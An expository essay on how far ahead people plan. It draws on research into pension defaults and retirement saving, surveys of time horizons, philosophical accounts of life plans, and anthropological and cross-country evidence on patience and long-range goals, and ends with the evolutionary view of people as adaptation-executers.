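The remaining three quarters may not plan over a lifetime either. Someone who planned seven months ahead and never thought about old age could easily pass this test. When Ganong and Noel fitted the standard model to the data, the best-fitting discount factor was about 0.89 a year, which gives a benefit 30 years away only about 3% of the weight of the same benefit today.

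### Pensions and defaults

Retirement saving requires people to look much further ahead. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement plan to which workers contribute part of their pay. New employees had previously needed to sign up. From April 1998 the company enrolled them automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. They could still choose a different contribution or fund, or opt out.

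Among employees with a similar length of service, 37% had joined the plan under the old rule, while 86% were in it under the new one. About three quarters of the participants hired under the new rule contributed exactly 3%, compared with about one in eight of those hired in the previous year.

A lifetime maximiser would hardly care which default the company had set, because her best contribution depends on her earnings, age and other savings, and changing her contribution took little effort. The company also added 50 cents for every dollar that established employees contributed, up to 6% of their pay. An established employee earning $30,000 who left her contribution at 3% gave up $450 a year that she could have had by contributing another $900.

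Employees may have kept the default for more sympathetic reasons than carelessness. Madrian and Shea suggest that some took it as investment advice. That would be reasonable for someone who found the problem too hard, but the company would then be planning for her without knowing about her other savings or how long she meant to work. Other employees may have intended to make a proper choice but put it off because of present bias.

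Madrian and Shea's simulations suggested that automatic enrolment could leave total savings in the plan lower after only a few years, according to a passage quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011). More people saved something, but people who would otherwise have chosen to contribute more stayed at the 3% default.

In 2014 Raj Chetty and colleagues found similar inertia among savers in Denmark. They estimated that about 85% of people did not respond to tax subsidies for pension saving. A lifetime planner would also notice extra pension contributions from an employer and save less elsewhere. But when employers automatically put more money into workers' pensions, most people didn't reduce their other saving, and their total saving rose.

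### Why do so many people reach retirement with enough?

The best-known evidence that most people reach retirement with enough savings, even though many neglect their pensions, comes from Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun (2006), in *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?* They used the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey that began in 1992 with people aged 51 to 61 and their spouses. For most of these people, they also had official earnings records going back as far as 1951.

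Scholz and colleagues calculated how much each of 6,322 households should have saved. They assumed a discount factor of 0.96 a year, a return of 4% after inflation, and a moderately strong aversion to risk. Their model covered children, taxes, state benefits, pensions, medical bills and the chance of dying at each age. They began at age 100, when the best decision is to spend whatever is left, and worked backwards one year at a time to find the best choice for every level of wealth and earnings. Then they fed in each household's actual earnings, from its first year of work to 1992, and compared the resulting wealth target with what the household had.

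Only 15.6% of households were below their targets, and the median shortfall among them was $5,260. The targets explained 86% of the variation in wealth between households, compared with 15.5% for a simple rule in which everyone saves the same fraction of income.

The fit is impressive, particularly because Scholz and colleagues did not adjust the discount factor or attitude to risk to improve it, but it is weaker evidence of lifetime planning than it looks.

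Having more than the target counts as success, even though in the model a household that saves too much has also made a mistake, because it could have enjoyed the money earlier. The median household had $102,600, while the median target was $63,116. Some of the extra may have been for bequests, since people who expected to leave a large inheritance tended to exceed their targets by more. But Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of it was deliberate.

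The 86% measures how well a straight line fits a plot of actual wealth against target wealth, not how close households came to their targets. If every household had saved exactly twice its target, the fit would have been 100%, though no household would have followed the model. The very rich also strongly influence such a figure.

The model's fit also depended heavily on the earnings records. The model assumed that each household knew its typical earnings from the start of working life, and Scholz and colleagues estimated these from what the household later earned. They argue, plausibly, that people have a fair idea of their prospects. When they instead gave all households of the same broad type the same expectations, the model explained 45% of the variation. It also explained about 23% of the changes in wealth between 1992 and 2000, which is far from a close fit but much better than the 7%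 explained by a statistical formula based on past earnings and other household characteristics.

Congress did much of the planning by requiring most American workers to pay into Social Security, the state pension. Among the poorest 30% of households by lifetime earnings, Social Security was worth more than private wealth and employer pensions combined. The median wealth target for the poorest tenth was only $2,050, because the state would provide most of what they needed. Scholz and colleagues calculate that if Social Security benefits were 25% lower, 37% of all households would fall short of their targets. Perhaps these households would have saved more if they had expected smaller pensions, but we can't tell from their wealth in 1992.

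Mortgages have a similar effect. People who make their monthly payments will own a house by their sixties, even if they have never worked out what they will need at eighty. Excluding half of housing wealth lowers the share of households that met their targets from 84% to 61%.

So a good fit could come from ordinary habits. A couple who repay a mortgage, accept the employer's pension and keep a few months' pay in the bank will build up more wealth if they earn more, and less if they have several children, as they would in the model. Scholz and colleagues showed that a single saving rate for everybody fits poorly, but they did not test a mixture of such habits. They concede that Americans could be preparing badly and the model could also be wrong, with the two errors cancelling out by chance.

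Habits of this kind also explain why the same people could save enough for retirement and still be unprepared when their unemployment benefits ended. Money in a house or pension is hard to spend, which protects it from a present-biased owner but makes it of little use in an emergency. Ganong and Noel estimate that the median person in their study had about $4,000 in easily available savings.

Whether people save enough also depends heavily on the definition of "enough". According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Will the real retirement crisis please stand up?*, Scholz and Seshadri found in 2008 that only 4% of households were below their optimal wealth. At the time, the National Retirement Risk Index, from researchers at Boston College, put 44% of working-age households at risk of a lower standard of living in retirement. The index is based on how much of their earlier income households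 will be able to replace, while Scholz and Seshadri's model allows spending to fall with age and after children leave home, so less saving counts as optimal.

### How far ahead do people look?

Researchers can also ask people directly how far ahead they plan. In the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve conducts every three years, interviewers ask families which time period is most important to them when they plan their saving and spending. The five possible answers range from a few months to more than ten years. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study have asked nearly the same question.

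Choosing the longest answer is only weak evidence that someone plans over a whole lifetime. A 30-year-old who follows the life-cycle model should be thinking about the next fifty or sixty years, but she would give the same answer as someone who looks eleven years ahead.

Most people's answers about spending fall far short of even that standard. In *Time Horizons Vary Between Financial Decisions*, Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues (2023) asked 609 members of a nationally representative American panel separate questions about spending and saving. The median horizon for spending was "next few months", and people gave longer horizons for saving. In *Everything in Its Own Time*, Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues (2025) point out that surveys with a single question seem to assume that people use one horizon for both.

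The life-cycle model assumes that people plan their spending and saving over the same horizon, because deciding how much of their pay to spend also decides how much they save. People who report different horizons for the two probably treat them as separate problems. For example, they might set aside money for retirement by one rule and manage the rest from month to month by another.

The exact horizons people report depend on how researchers ask. In *Question Design Matters*, Zimmerman, Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2026) randomly assigned 5,175 Americans to different sets of answer options. People whose options ran from less than a week to longer than the next year reported shorter horizons than people whose options covered longer periods. An older study found a similar effect for television. When the options went up to "more than 4.5 hours", 38% of people said they watched for more than two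 and a half hours, but only 16% did when the options stopped at "more than 2.5 hours". People seem to take the middle of the scale as normal. The options in the Survey of Consumer Finances probably distort horizons less than most, because Zimmerman and colleagues found that a similar range gave results closest to those from people who answered in their own words.

Asking which period is "most important" can also mislead, because a careful lifetime planner might truthfully choose the next few months if her rent is due then and her pension is already in order. The Center for Retirement Research's *Are Americans of All Ages and Income Levels Shortsighted About Their Finances?* reports that people's satisfaction with their finances depends much more on day-to-day needs than on distant ones such as retirement saving, but this may not mean they are shortsighted. A person who can't pay this month's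 bills has good reason to care more about them than about retirement, even if she is patient.

Psychologists avoid some of these difficulties by contacting people at random moments and asking what they were just thinking about, a method called experience sampling. In 2020 Roy Baumeister, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues published two such studies, the larger of which collected 6,686 reports over three days. People thought mostly about the present, often about the future and rarely about the past. Their thoughts about the future often involved plans. In an earlier study, Arnaud D'Argembeau and colleagues asked people to record every thought they had about the future during a day. People recorded about 59 on average, or one every 16 minutes awake, mostly about the near future.

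These studies show that people look ahead all the time, usually to things like tomorrow's meeting or tonight's dinner. But how often people think about a period is a poor measure of how much it matters to them. Someone could spend one afternoon choosing a pension at 30, never think about it again, and be richer at 70 because of it. To find out whether people plan decades ahead, we would have to look at the few occasions when they can make such decisions. The evidence on defaults suggests that many people make no active choice on those occasions.

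### Should people plan their whole lives?

The best-known philosophical case for treating all this as a failing comes from John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that what is good for a person depends on the most rational plan of life for her. Such a plan must follow certain principles of rational choice, such as using effective means to one's ends and preferring a plan that achieves everything another plan would and more. Among the plans that follow these principles, it must also be the one she would choose after careful thought, with full knowledge of the relevant facts and consequences.

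Rawls also held that a person should care equally about all parts of her life. She may discount a distant benefit because it is uncertain, but not merely because it is distant. This is stricter than Samuelson's formula, which allows any steady discount rate. Rawls was less strict in other ways. He expected people to plan the distant future only vaguely and fill in the details later, and he thought they should stop deliberating when further thought was no longer worth the effort.

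In his 1999 essay *The Idea of a Life Plan*, Charles Larmore objected to the idea of planning life as a whole. He argued that much of what makes a life good comes to us unexpectedly, and that we often could not have recognised it as good beforehand. For example, a student who plans to become a tax lawyer might take a summer job on an archaeological dig because she needs the money, and discover that she loves it. The job would then have given her a better goal than the one she had planned for.

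Rawls can partly answer this by saying that a sensible plan leaves room for surprises, and the student might have set aside her summers for trying new things. But to weigh a surprise against other options, she would need some idea of how good it might be, and she could not have had much idea before she tried it. Rawls can also say that the archaeologist's life is the one she would have planned with full knowledge. That may be true, but it makes the plan a way to judge her life in hindsight, which doesn't help someone decide what to do next summer. Larmore's objection seems strongest where our wants are likely to change. It is weaker for pensions, because we can be fairly sure that we will want food and heating at eighty.

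Galen Strawson raises a different objection in *Against Narrativity* (2004), arguing that people differ in how they experience themselves over time. Some feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Others, whom he calls Episodic, don't feel this. They know they are the same human being who went to school decades ago, but don't feel that those years happened to the self they are now. Strawson counts himself among the Episodics and says he has no sense of his life as a story. He rejects both the claim that everyone experiences life as a story and the claim that everyone should.

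His evidence is mostly his own experience and that of writers such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf. That is enough to refute a claim about all human beings, but we can't tell from it how many people are like this. It also doesn't show that an Episodic person has no reason to save. A man who feels no connection with himself at eighty still knows that someone will have to live on his pension, and he may feel responsible for that person, as he would for an elderly relative.

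The feeling may still affect how much people save. In one experiment published in 2011 by Hal Hershfield and colleagues, people who saw digitally aged images of themselves put about twice as much of a hypothetical $1,000 into retirement savings as people who saw themselves at their present age. The sample was small.

Michael Bratman's account of planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) fits the evidence better than the idea that people plan for a whole life. In his account, people have too little time and attention to work out the best action at every moment, so they make plans that settle some questions and leave others open. A couple might decide in March to move to Lyon in September, without knowing where they will live or how they will get there. The decision gives them problems to solve, such as finding a flat, and rules out options that conflict with it, such as signing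 another year's lease at home. It also lets each rely on what the other will do.

These plans are stable but open to revision. The couple don't reconsider Lyon every morning, though they will if a job offer falls through. Bratman defends this against the objection that it is irrational to follow a plan when a fresh calculation would favour something else. He argues that checking takes time and effort, and that a habit of reconsidering only in certain circumstances can serve people well even if it sometimes leads them to miss a better option. On this view, people aren't at fault merely for not planning a whole life, but they may well be at fault for not preparing for the end of unemployment benefit, since they know the date and have plenty of reason to think about it.

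Bratman's account covers how people pursue their ends, but covers less about how completely an end can take over a life. Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, distinguishes life plans from life goals. A life plan is something a person works towards within limits, usually because it meets needs such as status or company. A life goal is something she wants for its own sake and pursues in every part of her life, looking for better ways to achieve it and trying not to lose interest in it. Gloor's example is a doctor who cares deeply about saving lives at his hospital, but never asks whether he could save more by changing his career or giving money to reduce poverty abroad. The doctor has a life plan, which would become a life goal if he arranged everything around saving as many lives as possible.

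Both life plans and life goals, in Gloor's terms, can be long-range. The emigrant who sends money home to build a house probably has only a life plan, because he does not organise the rest of his life around it. Some life goals also have no final outcome to maximise. A woman's life goal may be to be a good parent, which is mostly a matter of how she behaves from day to day.

People with life goals come closest to the single-minded planning that economists attribute to everyone, but they may be poor maximisers of their own lifetime utility. Gloor notes that such a goal can pull people away from their own needs, and that someone who cares only about a distant result may treat the decades before it as only a means. For example, a revolutionary who spends thirty years in prison for her cause has planned further ahead than almost anyone in the Health and Retirement Study, but she may have no savings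 for her old age.

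## How common are long-range goals in different societies?

Most of the evidence on saving and planning comes from rich countries, where researchers can study bank accounts and pension records. People who live mainly by hunting or small-scale farming leave few such records, and money can't buy many of the things they want. Anthropologists have disagreed sharply about how far ahead these people think. Some concluded that whole peoples live almost entirely in the present. Others described men in similar societies who waited more than ten years for brides who had not been born when the wait began.

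### What would count as evidence?

Asking people is the simplest way to find out whether they have a goal ten or more years away, but their actions are better evidence, because it is easy to claim a goal without acting on it. A father may tell a visitor that he wants his daughter to become a nurse only because it is customary to say so. If he sells two goats every year to pay for her schooling, we have a much better reason to believe him. Even then, we would want to know whether the schooling brings him any earlier benefit, such as a free school lunch for her or the respect of his neighbours.

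People also leave behind buildings and institutions that outlast them. In Yazd, one of the driest cities in Iran, residents built reservoirs and underground channels to keep the little rain that falls in winter (Harati and Talhelm, 2023). Such works can serve a city for centuries, but the builders needed water too, so even someone with only five years to live would have had good reason to help dig. Later generations may have maintained the channels because it was the custom, without thinking about their own grandchildren. An old building or institution is therefore good evidence that people's actions served a distant end, but weaker evidence that they had that end in mind.

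Economists and many anthropologists have measured patience instead, by offering people a small reward now or a larger one later. This is a weak proxy for long-range goals, because the delay is rarely more than a year and the choice can depend on whether a person is hungry, trusts the researcher, or will have to share the reward. An emigrant who borrows at very high interest rates while building a house for his retirement would look impatient in such a test.

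Measured patience predicts some decisions poorly, even where it ought to matter. Godoy, Kirby and Wilkie (2001), in *Tenure security, private time preference, and use of natural resources*, studied 443 households in 42 villages in the Bolivian lowlands. Among three of the peoples in the study, differences in patience had only a small effect on how much old forest, fish and game households used, although a family that cares about the future has a reason to leave some for later years.

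### Immediate and delayed returns

The British anthropologist James Woodburn made the best-known attempt to classify societies by how long people wait for the results of their work. He began his research in 1957 and spent almost three years among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania (Power, *James Woodburn (1934–2022)*). He set out his classification in a 1982 paper, which P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* quotes at length.

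In an immediate-return society, people eat food on the day they get it or over the next few days, don't store it, and use tools they can easily replace. In a delayed-return society, people hold rights over things that yield a return over months or years, such as boats, fish traps, beehives, stored food, or wild plants and herds that people have tended. Woodburn also included the rights that men in some societies hold over their female relatives, whom they give in marriage to other men. Nearly all farming societies and some hunter-gatherer societies are delayed-return.

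The Hadza were Woodburn's main example of immediate return. They lived in camps of a dozen or two people and moved often. A hunter who killed a large animal could not stockpile dried meat or use it to attract followers, because everyone else in camp expected a share. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* quotes the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, who explains that Hadza sharing is often a response to direct demands. If someone has a big pile of food, the person next to him will say that he has a lot and should hand some over.

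The Hadza also discouraged people from accumulating beads and arrowheads, although these are easy to carry. In large camps, men spent more time gambling than getting food, which kept knives, pipes and metal-headed arrows changing hands. Men couldn't stake their hunting bows, so they could always feed themselves. Martin and Shirk argue in *Immediate-Return Societies* that people in societies like the Hadza's avoid formal, long-term obligations because a debt gives one person power over another. They may accept pots from a villager and promise to bring meat or honey in a few weeks, but they break most of these promises.

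The Kwakwaka'wakw, on the coast of British Columbia, also lived from wild food but stored a lot of it. In the nineteenth century they dried and smoked salmon in the warmer months and spent the winter in large plank houses. Families owned fishing sites and inherited names and ranks. To claim an important name, a family held a potlatch, a feast at which it gave guests blankets and other goods. The guests served as witnesses and later gave feasts of their own. The anthropologist Franz Boas reported in 1897 that a boy prepared for this life by borrowing blankets from other members of his tribe, and that he had to repay them with 100% interest after a year or more. His family was helping him towards a position that he might not hold until middle age.

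Woodburn's distinction is a poor guide to how far ahead people plan, because storing salmon for the winter requires planning only about six months ahead, and most crops ripen within a year. The long-range goal in this example is the boy's rank, and the salmon only helps him attain it. In *Egalitarian Societies*, Woodburn was explaining equality and did not claim to measure ambition. Layton (2005), in *Are immediate-return strategies adaptive?*, also argues that "delayed return" combines several things, such as technology and the control of territory, which can each suit different environments. People might have one without the others.

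### Stock cubes in the Congo Basin

Salali and Migliano (2015), in *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions*, tested whether people are less patient in an immediate-return society. They studied 164 Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers and 22 neighbouring Bantu farmers in the Republic of Congo. Of the BaYaka, 53 lived in two forest camps and got most of their food by hunting and gathering. The other 111 lived in a logging town, where wage work was more common and people bought most of their food. The researchers offered each person a choice of stock cubes, which people in the region prize as a flavouring: one that day or five the next day.

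The results imply that about 81% of people in the forest camps took the single cube, compared with 45% of the BaYaka in town and 41% of the farmers. Salali and Migliano describe the forest group as discounting the future five times as much as the town group, but this figure is a ratio of odds. In the forest, about four people took one cube for every person who waited, while in town the numbers who took one cube and who waited were nearly equal.

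Salali and Migliano think that impatience is sensible where neighbours can demand a share of whatever someone has. Five cubes tomorrow may be worth little more to her than one if she has to give four away. They also suggest that preferring immediate rewards stops anyone from getting rich, which protects the sharing that everyone relies on when food runs short.

Whatever explains the choice, people can't be applying the discount rate it implies to everything. Someone who preferred one cube today to five tomorrow, and discounted all benefits at the same steady rate, would value a benefit a week away at less than 1/78,000 of the same benefit today. She would have little reason to make a basket, let alone raise a child. Men in the forest camps also paid bride price, which Salali and Migliano treat as something a man has to plan and save for. Among the 38 BaYaka men with both kinds of data, the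 amount a man had paid did not predict his choice of cubes, though such a small sample could easily miss a modest link.

The comparison between forest and town is also hard to interpret. The town had more people, more wage work, permanent houses and probably less sharing, and Salali and Migliano accept that they can't separate the effects of these differences. Patient people may also have been more likely to move there. Salali and Migliano doubt that this fully explains the difference in patience, because researchers in Madagascar and Bolivia have also found that people who live partly by foraging are less patient than comparison groups. To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same people before and after they moved.

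According to *Social ties in the Congo Basin*, some BaYaka in market towns reportedly invest up to four months' wages in new dances for forest spirits. Spending on that scale is hard to reconcile with living from day to day, although we don't know how soon they expect to benefit.

### Sweets and money among the Tsimane'

The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon hunt, fish and grow crops in forest clearings. A team led by the anthropologist Ricardo Godoy and including the psychologist Kris Kirby tested their patience several times. In a pilot study published in 1999, the team offered 257 adults a choice between one sweet immediately and two at the end of an interview of about two hours. People with more education were more likely to want the sweet immediately.

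The researchers then tried longer delays. From May 1999, they visited about 150 people in two villages every three months for a year. On each visit, people made eight choices about money and seven about sweets, with delays of 7 to 157 days. For example, they could choose 3.1 bolivianos (about 50 US cents) today or 8.5 in a week. To make the choices real, the researchers picked one choice of each kind at random and gave people what they had chosen.

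They estimated each person's impatience with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD),

where V is the present value of a reward A that arrives after D days, and a higher k means more impatience. The average k was 0.143 for money and 0.172 for sweets. With a k of 0.143, a sum of money loses half its value if it is a week away. Such a person would wait a week for 8.5 bolivianos instead of taking 3.1 now, but would take 4.1 now instead of waiting 20 days for 7.5. The team concluded that the Tsimane' were more impatient than people in Western societies. This time, people with more education were less impatient, the opposite of the result in the pilot.

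If patience is a lasting trait, the people who are most patient on one visit should also be among the most patient on the next. Between the first two visits, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.12 for sweets and 0.004 for money. Between the last two, it was 0.46 for sweets and 0.32 for money. The researchers think people came to understand the task better and trust them more. If so, the first visit's results mostly reflected confusion and distrust. The stock-cube experiment had only one round.

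People could also choose for good reasons unrelated to patience. Some mothers took the sweets immediately to quiet restless children during the interview. In remote places there was little to spend cash on, so people lost nothing by waiting for it.

The longest delay was only about five months, so the answers can't show whether a Tsimane' mother has plans for her children as adults. Where families moved is more informative. By 2004, 51 of the participants had left the study. About a fifth of them had moved nearer to towns, which had schools, medical care and jobs, while a third had moved further away, to places with better hunting, fishing and farming. A family that moves so that a child can go to school may well have a long-range goal, but we would need to know that it hadn't moved mainly for a job.

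### Comparing countries

The widest comparison of patience is the Global Preference Survey, which the economist Armin Falk and colleagues described in 2018. In 2012, interviewers asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries to choose between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months. They adjusted the later payment over five questions to find the amount for which each person would wait. The researchers scaled the sums to local incomes and told people to assume that prices would not rise. They also asked people how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more in the future.

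People in northern and western Europe and in rich English-speaking countries were the most patient on average. But nationality accounted for only about 14% of the variation in patience between individuals, so people from the same country often differed far more than the national averages did. Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, which largely disappears when a thousand people are averaged. In 2022 Uwe Sunde and several of the same researchers reported that average patience could account for about 40% of the differences in income per head between countries. We can't conclude that patience made the countries rich, because having money also makes it easier to wait.

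Oded Galor and Ömer Özak (2016) argued that some of these differences began with farming. A farmer has to work and save seed for a harvest months away, and the wait brings more food where land can yield more. Patient people would therefore have done especially well in such places and passed their habits on to their children. Because patient farmers might also have produced better harvests, Galor and Özak estimated potential yields from climate and soil. They also used the spread of crops across the Atlantic after 1500, because maize and potatoes raised potential yields much more in some places than in others. Higher potential yields went with greater "long-term orientation", a score that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare countries. Galor and Özak found a similar pattern among the children of immigrants in Europe, so present conditions in the parents' home countries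 can't be the whole explanation.

Harati and Talhelm proposed a different cause, a long history of water scarcity. They compared Yazd with Shiraz, a wetter Iranian city with the same main language and religion, and then looked for the same effect elsewhere.

| Method | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of a typical local person | 331 students in Yazd and Shiraz | Higher long-term orientation in Yazd (d = 0.27) |
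| Advertisements for a stable job and a flexible one | 182 applicants in the two cities | 68% of applicants in Yazd chose the stable job, and 43% in Shiraz |
| Reading a forecast of water shortage or surplus | 211 students in Tehran | Higher long-term orientation after reading about a shortage (d = 0.48) |
| Survey scores and freshwater supplies | 82 countries | Lower long-term orientation where water was plentiful (r = 0.29 in size) |

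Here d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.27 is small. If we picked one student from each city at random, the one from Yazd would give the higher rating about 58% of the time.

The Iranian results are weaker than they look. Yazd has a reputation for thrift and Shiraz for wine and poetry, so students who rated a typical local person may have repeated these stereotypes. Harati and Talhelm ran the job experiment to avoid this problem, since the applicants did not know they were being studied. But an applicant might want a permanent contract to cover her monthly rent rather than to pursue a goal ten years away. The evidence on savings is also unclear, because Harati and Talhelm report in their text that Yazd saved 46% more than Shiraz as a share of its economy, but in their table Shiraz has the higher figure.

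The water explanation also seems to conflict with the one for the BaYaka. Salali and Migliano argue that people who risk running short of food do best to take what they can get now, while Harati and Talhelm argue that people who risk running short of water learn to save it. Both could be true if scarcity encourages saving only where people can keep what they save. A hunter's neighbours can ask for meat the day it is caught, but a city with a reservoir and rules about who may use it can store water until summer.

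A more serious difficulty is that different measures of looking ahead barely agree. Hofstede's national scores for long-term orientation rest on three survey questions, including one about whether children should learn thrift at home. The Tehran students also completed a questionnaire about "future orientation", covering planning and delaying gratification. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.17, so they shared about 3% of their variation. The United States is one of the most patient countries in the Global Preference Survey but scores only 26 on Hofstede's scale, on which South Korea scores 100.

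Countries are not independent evidence. Sweden and Norway are similar partly because they share a history, so if both are patient and have the same climate, they should count as little more than one case. Harati and Talhelm allowed for this by grouping countries into ten cultural regions, and the link with water remained. This was a reasonable precaution, but some countries within a region are more closely related than others. After the researchers accounted for other national differences, water explained 6% of the variation in long-term orientation.

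Survey questions may not mean the same thing everywhere, even when carefully translated. Harati and Talhelm describe a study in which Canadians rated themselves as more interdependent than Japanese people did, probably because each group compared itself with its own neighbours. A Swede who says she is fairly willing to give things up for the future may likewise be comparing herself with other Swedes. Asking people to choose between money now and more money later avoids this problem, but mistrust can make patient people look impatient, especially where they have seen banks fail and officials disappear with deposits.

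### Marriages, ancestors and initiations

Descriptions of how people live are a better guide to what they are working towards. Marriage provides some of the clearest examples. The Tiwi live on two islands off northern Australia, where they used to hunt, fish and gather, and stored little food. The anthropologist Jane Goodale, who worked there in the 1950s, described how a father chose a future son-in-law for his daughter when she reached puberty, by which time she normally had a husband. The chosen man gained the right to marry any daughters she might have, and in return he had to bring her food and help her. He might wait well over ten years for a wife, and she might have only sons.

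The son-in-law in this arrangement made real sacrifices for years in pursuit of a distant and uncertain goal. He probably also enjoyed the standing that came from an alliance with the girl's family, but he would have had much less reason to serve without the prospect of a wife. The women had far less say, so the custom is better evidence of men's goals than of women's.

Woodburn counted Aboriginal Australian societies as delayed-return because men held rights of this kind. Power reports that Woodburn also linked men's control over where women went in marriage to the original shift from immediate to delayed return. This fits the Tiwi well because their long-range planning centred on marriage and did not depend on storing food.

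The marriage customs of the !Kung of the Kalahari are hard to reconcile with the idea that foragers live in the present, even though Woodburn classed the !Kung as an immediate-return society. Lorna Marshall, who studied them in the 1950s, reported that parents often began arranging marriages when their children were small. A husband then lived with his wife's parents and hunted for them, traditionally until the couple had three children. Since !Kung women usually had children about four years apart, this could take ten years.

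The !Kung also had lasting gift partnerships, called *hxaro*. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found that partners exchanged beads, arrows, blankets and other goods, often with long gaps between a gift and its return. Some partners lived as much as 200 kilometres apart, and people could inherit partnerships from their parents. When food ran short in 1974, about half the people in one area went to stay with partners elsewhere. Each gift also had the more immediate purpose of keeping up a friendship. But people who shared their meat within days also maintained relationships that they might not need for decades.

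Bringing up children may be the most widespread long-range goal, but it is hard to identify from what parents do. A mother feeds her son because he is hungry now. A forager may need many years to become a good hunter, but he can learn much of what he needs by playing and following older people, without any adult planning it. The evidence is stronger when parents give something up for a skill or position that a child will use only as an adult, as Kwakwaka'wakw families did.

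Other goals concern what happens after a person's death. Meyer Fortes, who studied the Tallensi farmers of northern Ghana in the 1930s, wrote that a man could become an ancestor only if he left descendants to make offerings to him. This gave Tallensi men a reason to marry, to pay cattle for their wives and to stay on good terms with their sons. But sons also helped in the fields, and we can't tell from Fortes's account of Tallensi religion how many men married in order to become ancestors.

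Initiation systems can take even longer. Among the Borana, herders in southern Ethiopia and northern Kenya, men pass through a series of grades called *gadaa*, most of which last eight years. According to the anthropologist Asmarom Legesse, who described the system in 1973, a son enters it forty years behind his father. Each group of men waits decades for its eight years in power. Most of them can move through the grades without planning. But a man who hopes to lead his group has a long-range goal, because he has to build a reputation long before the group takes office.

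### Peoples said to have no future

Some scholars nevertheless wrote that whole peoples had little or no sense of the future. In 1956, the anthropologists Daryll Forde and Mary Douglas described people "never forecasting the distant future" and called long-term planning "impossible" for them. Martin and Shirk quote this passage as evidence that immediate-return societies have an extreme focus on the present.

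When Woodburn asked people in a Hadza camp about their plans, their answers were hardly ever correct. He realised that they had no way of deciding together when to move, so anyone he asked could only guess what the others would do. Their wrong answers therefore did not show that they were incapable of planning. He added that the Hadza did not usually commit themselves to plans, which does distinguish them from the Tiwi. But people who avoid commitments can still imagine the future. If, as Martin and Shirk argue, people avoid debts because a creditor might later have power over them, they must be thinking ahead.

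Ethnographers also rarely stay long enough to see a ten-year project from beginning to end. Someone who spends two or three years in a camp will watch hundreds of hunts, and may well come away thinking that people there think about little else.

Other claims of this kind relied on language. The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf wrote in the 1930s that the Hopi language of Arizona had no words or grammatical forms that referred directly to time. In 1983 Ekkehart Malotki published a book of more than 600 pages on Hopi expressions for time, including a verb ending that speakers use for future events. The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti claimed in 1969 that time in traditional African thought had a long past and "virtually no future". He based this partly on two Kenyan languages, in which he said the future tenses reached at most about two years ahead. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied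 that this was untrue of the Akan in his own country, who have ordinary words for the distant future.

Even if Mbiti was right about the tenses, people can plan for a time that their verbs don't mark. Chinese speakers, for example, naturally say "I go tomorrow". The economist Keith Chen argued in 2013 that speakers of languages like this save more, because the future seems closer to them. His evidence was a correlation across many languages, but speakers of related languages often share customs as well as grammar. When Seán Roberts, James Winters and Chen accounted for this in 2015, the link became much weaker. Grammar is therefore poor evidence for or against long-range planning.

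### What proportion of people have long-range goals?

People in foraging, herding and farming societies on several continents have made arrangements that serve ends ten or more years away. People can therefore have long-range goals without granaries, schools or savings accounts. We can't estimate how many people have such goals from this evidence, because anthropologists tend to write about striking customs, and we can't learn from a description of a custom how many people cared about its purpose. Some societies probably encourage long-range goals more than others. A Hadza man who couldn't accumulate property or hold others to their promises would have had fewer ways to pursue such a goal than a Kwakwaka'wakw chief.

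The large international surveys don't measure how common long-range goals are. Falk and colleagues measured patience over one year, and Hofstede's scores come from questions about values such as thrift. A person could score high on both and have no goal beyond saving more money. A Tiwi man who had served his mother-in-law for a decade might still have chosen one stock cube today over five tomorrow.

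A better estimate could begin with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 societies that George Murdock and Douglas White selected in 1969 to reduce the chance that societies shared customs because of common ancestry. Researchers could count how many of these societies had customs such as promising infants in marriage or preparing children for a particular rank. To count goals too, researchers would have to ask a random sample of people in living societies, probably more than once given the Tsimane' results, what they hoped to bring about in ten years or more and what they had recently done or given up for it.

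The answer also depends on whether we count people or societies. Martin and Shirk put the combined population of today's immediate-return societies in the tens of thousands, so even if none of these people had a long-range goal, the proportion for humanity as a whole would hardly change. Foragers' goals would matter much more to an estimate covering all of human history, because for most of it everyone lived from wild food. But we can't assume that early humans had the same goals as the Hadza or the !Kung. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticises a tradition of treating hunter-gatherer societies as all alike and assuming that our distant ancestors must have shared their equality, and the same caution applies to how far ahead those ancestors looked.

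## Why did natural selection give people many wants and not one goal?

Anthropologists have described people working towards long-range goals as different as a wife, a high rank, and offerings from their sons after death. Natural selection favours traits according to a single measure, fitness, which is the expected contribution of a trait's bearers to later generations. Yet hardly anyone wants only to leave descendants. Even the Tallensi man who needed descendants wanted them so that he could become an ancestor. Someone who wanted only to leave descendants would be an extreme long-horizon maximiser, because she would judge every meal and friendship by its effect on generations she would never meet.

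### Carrying out adaptations

In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its earlier bearers to reproduce. An animal carries out its adaptations when the right conditions arise, whether or not they still help it to reproduce. In a longer passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and adjust her behaviour to suit it. Selection only makes traits more or less common, depending on how well their bearers reproduced.

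The anthropologist Donald Symons argued for the same view. He pointed out that if men wanted to maximise their fitness, they would compete fiercely for the chance to donate to sperm banks. A donor can have dozens of children while giving up almost nothing, yet most men never consider donating, even though many clinics pay donors.

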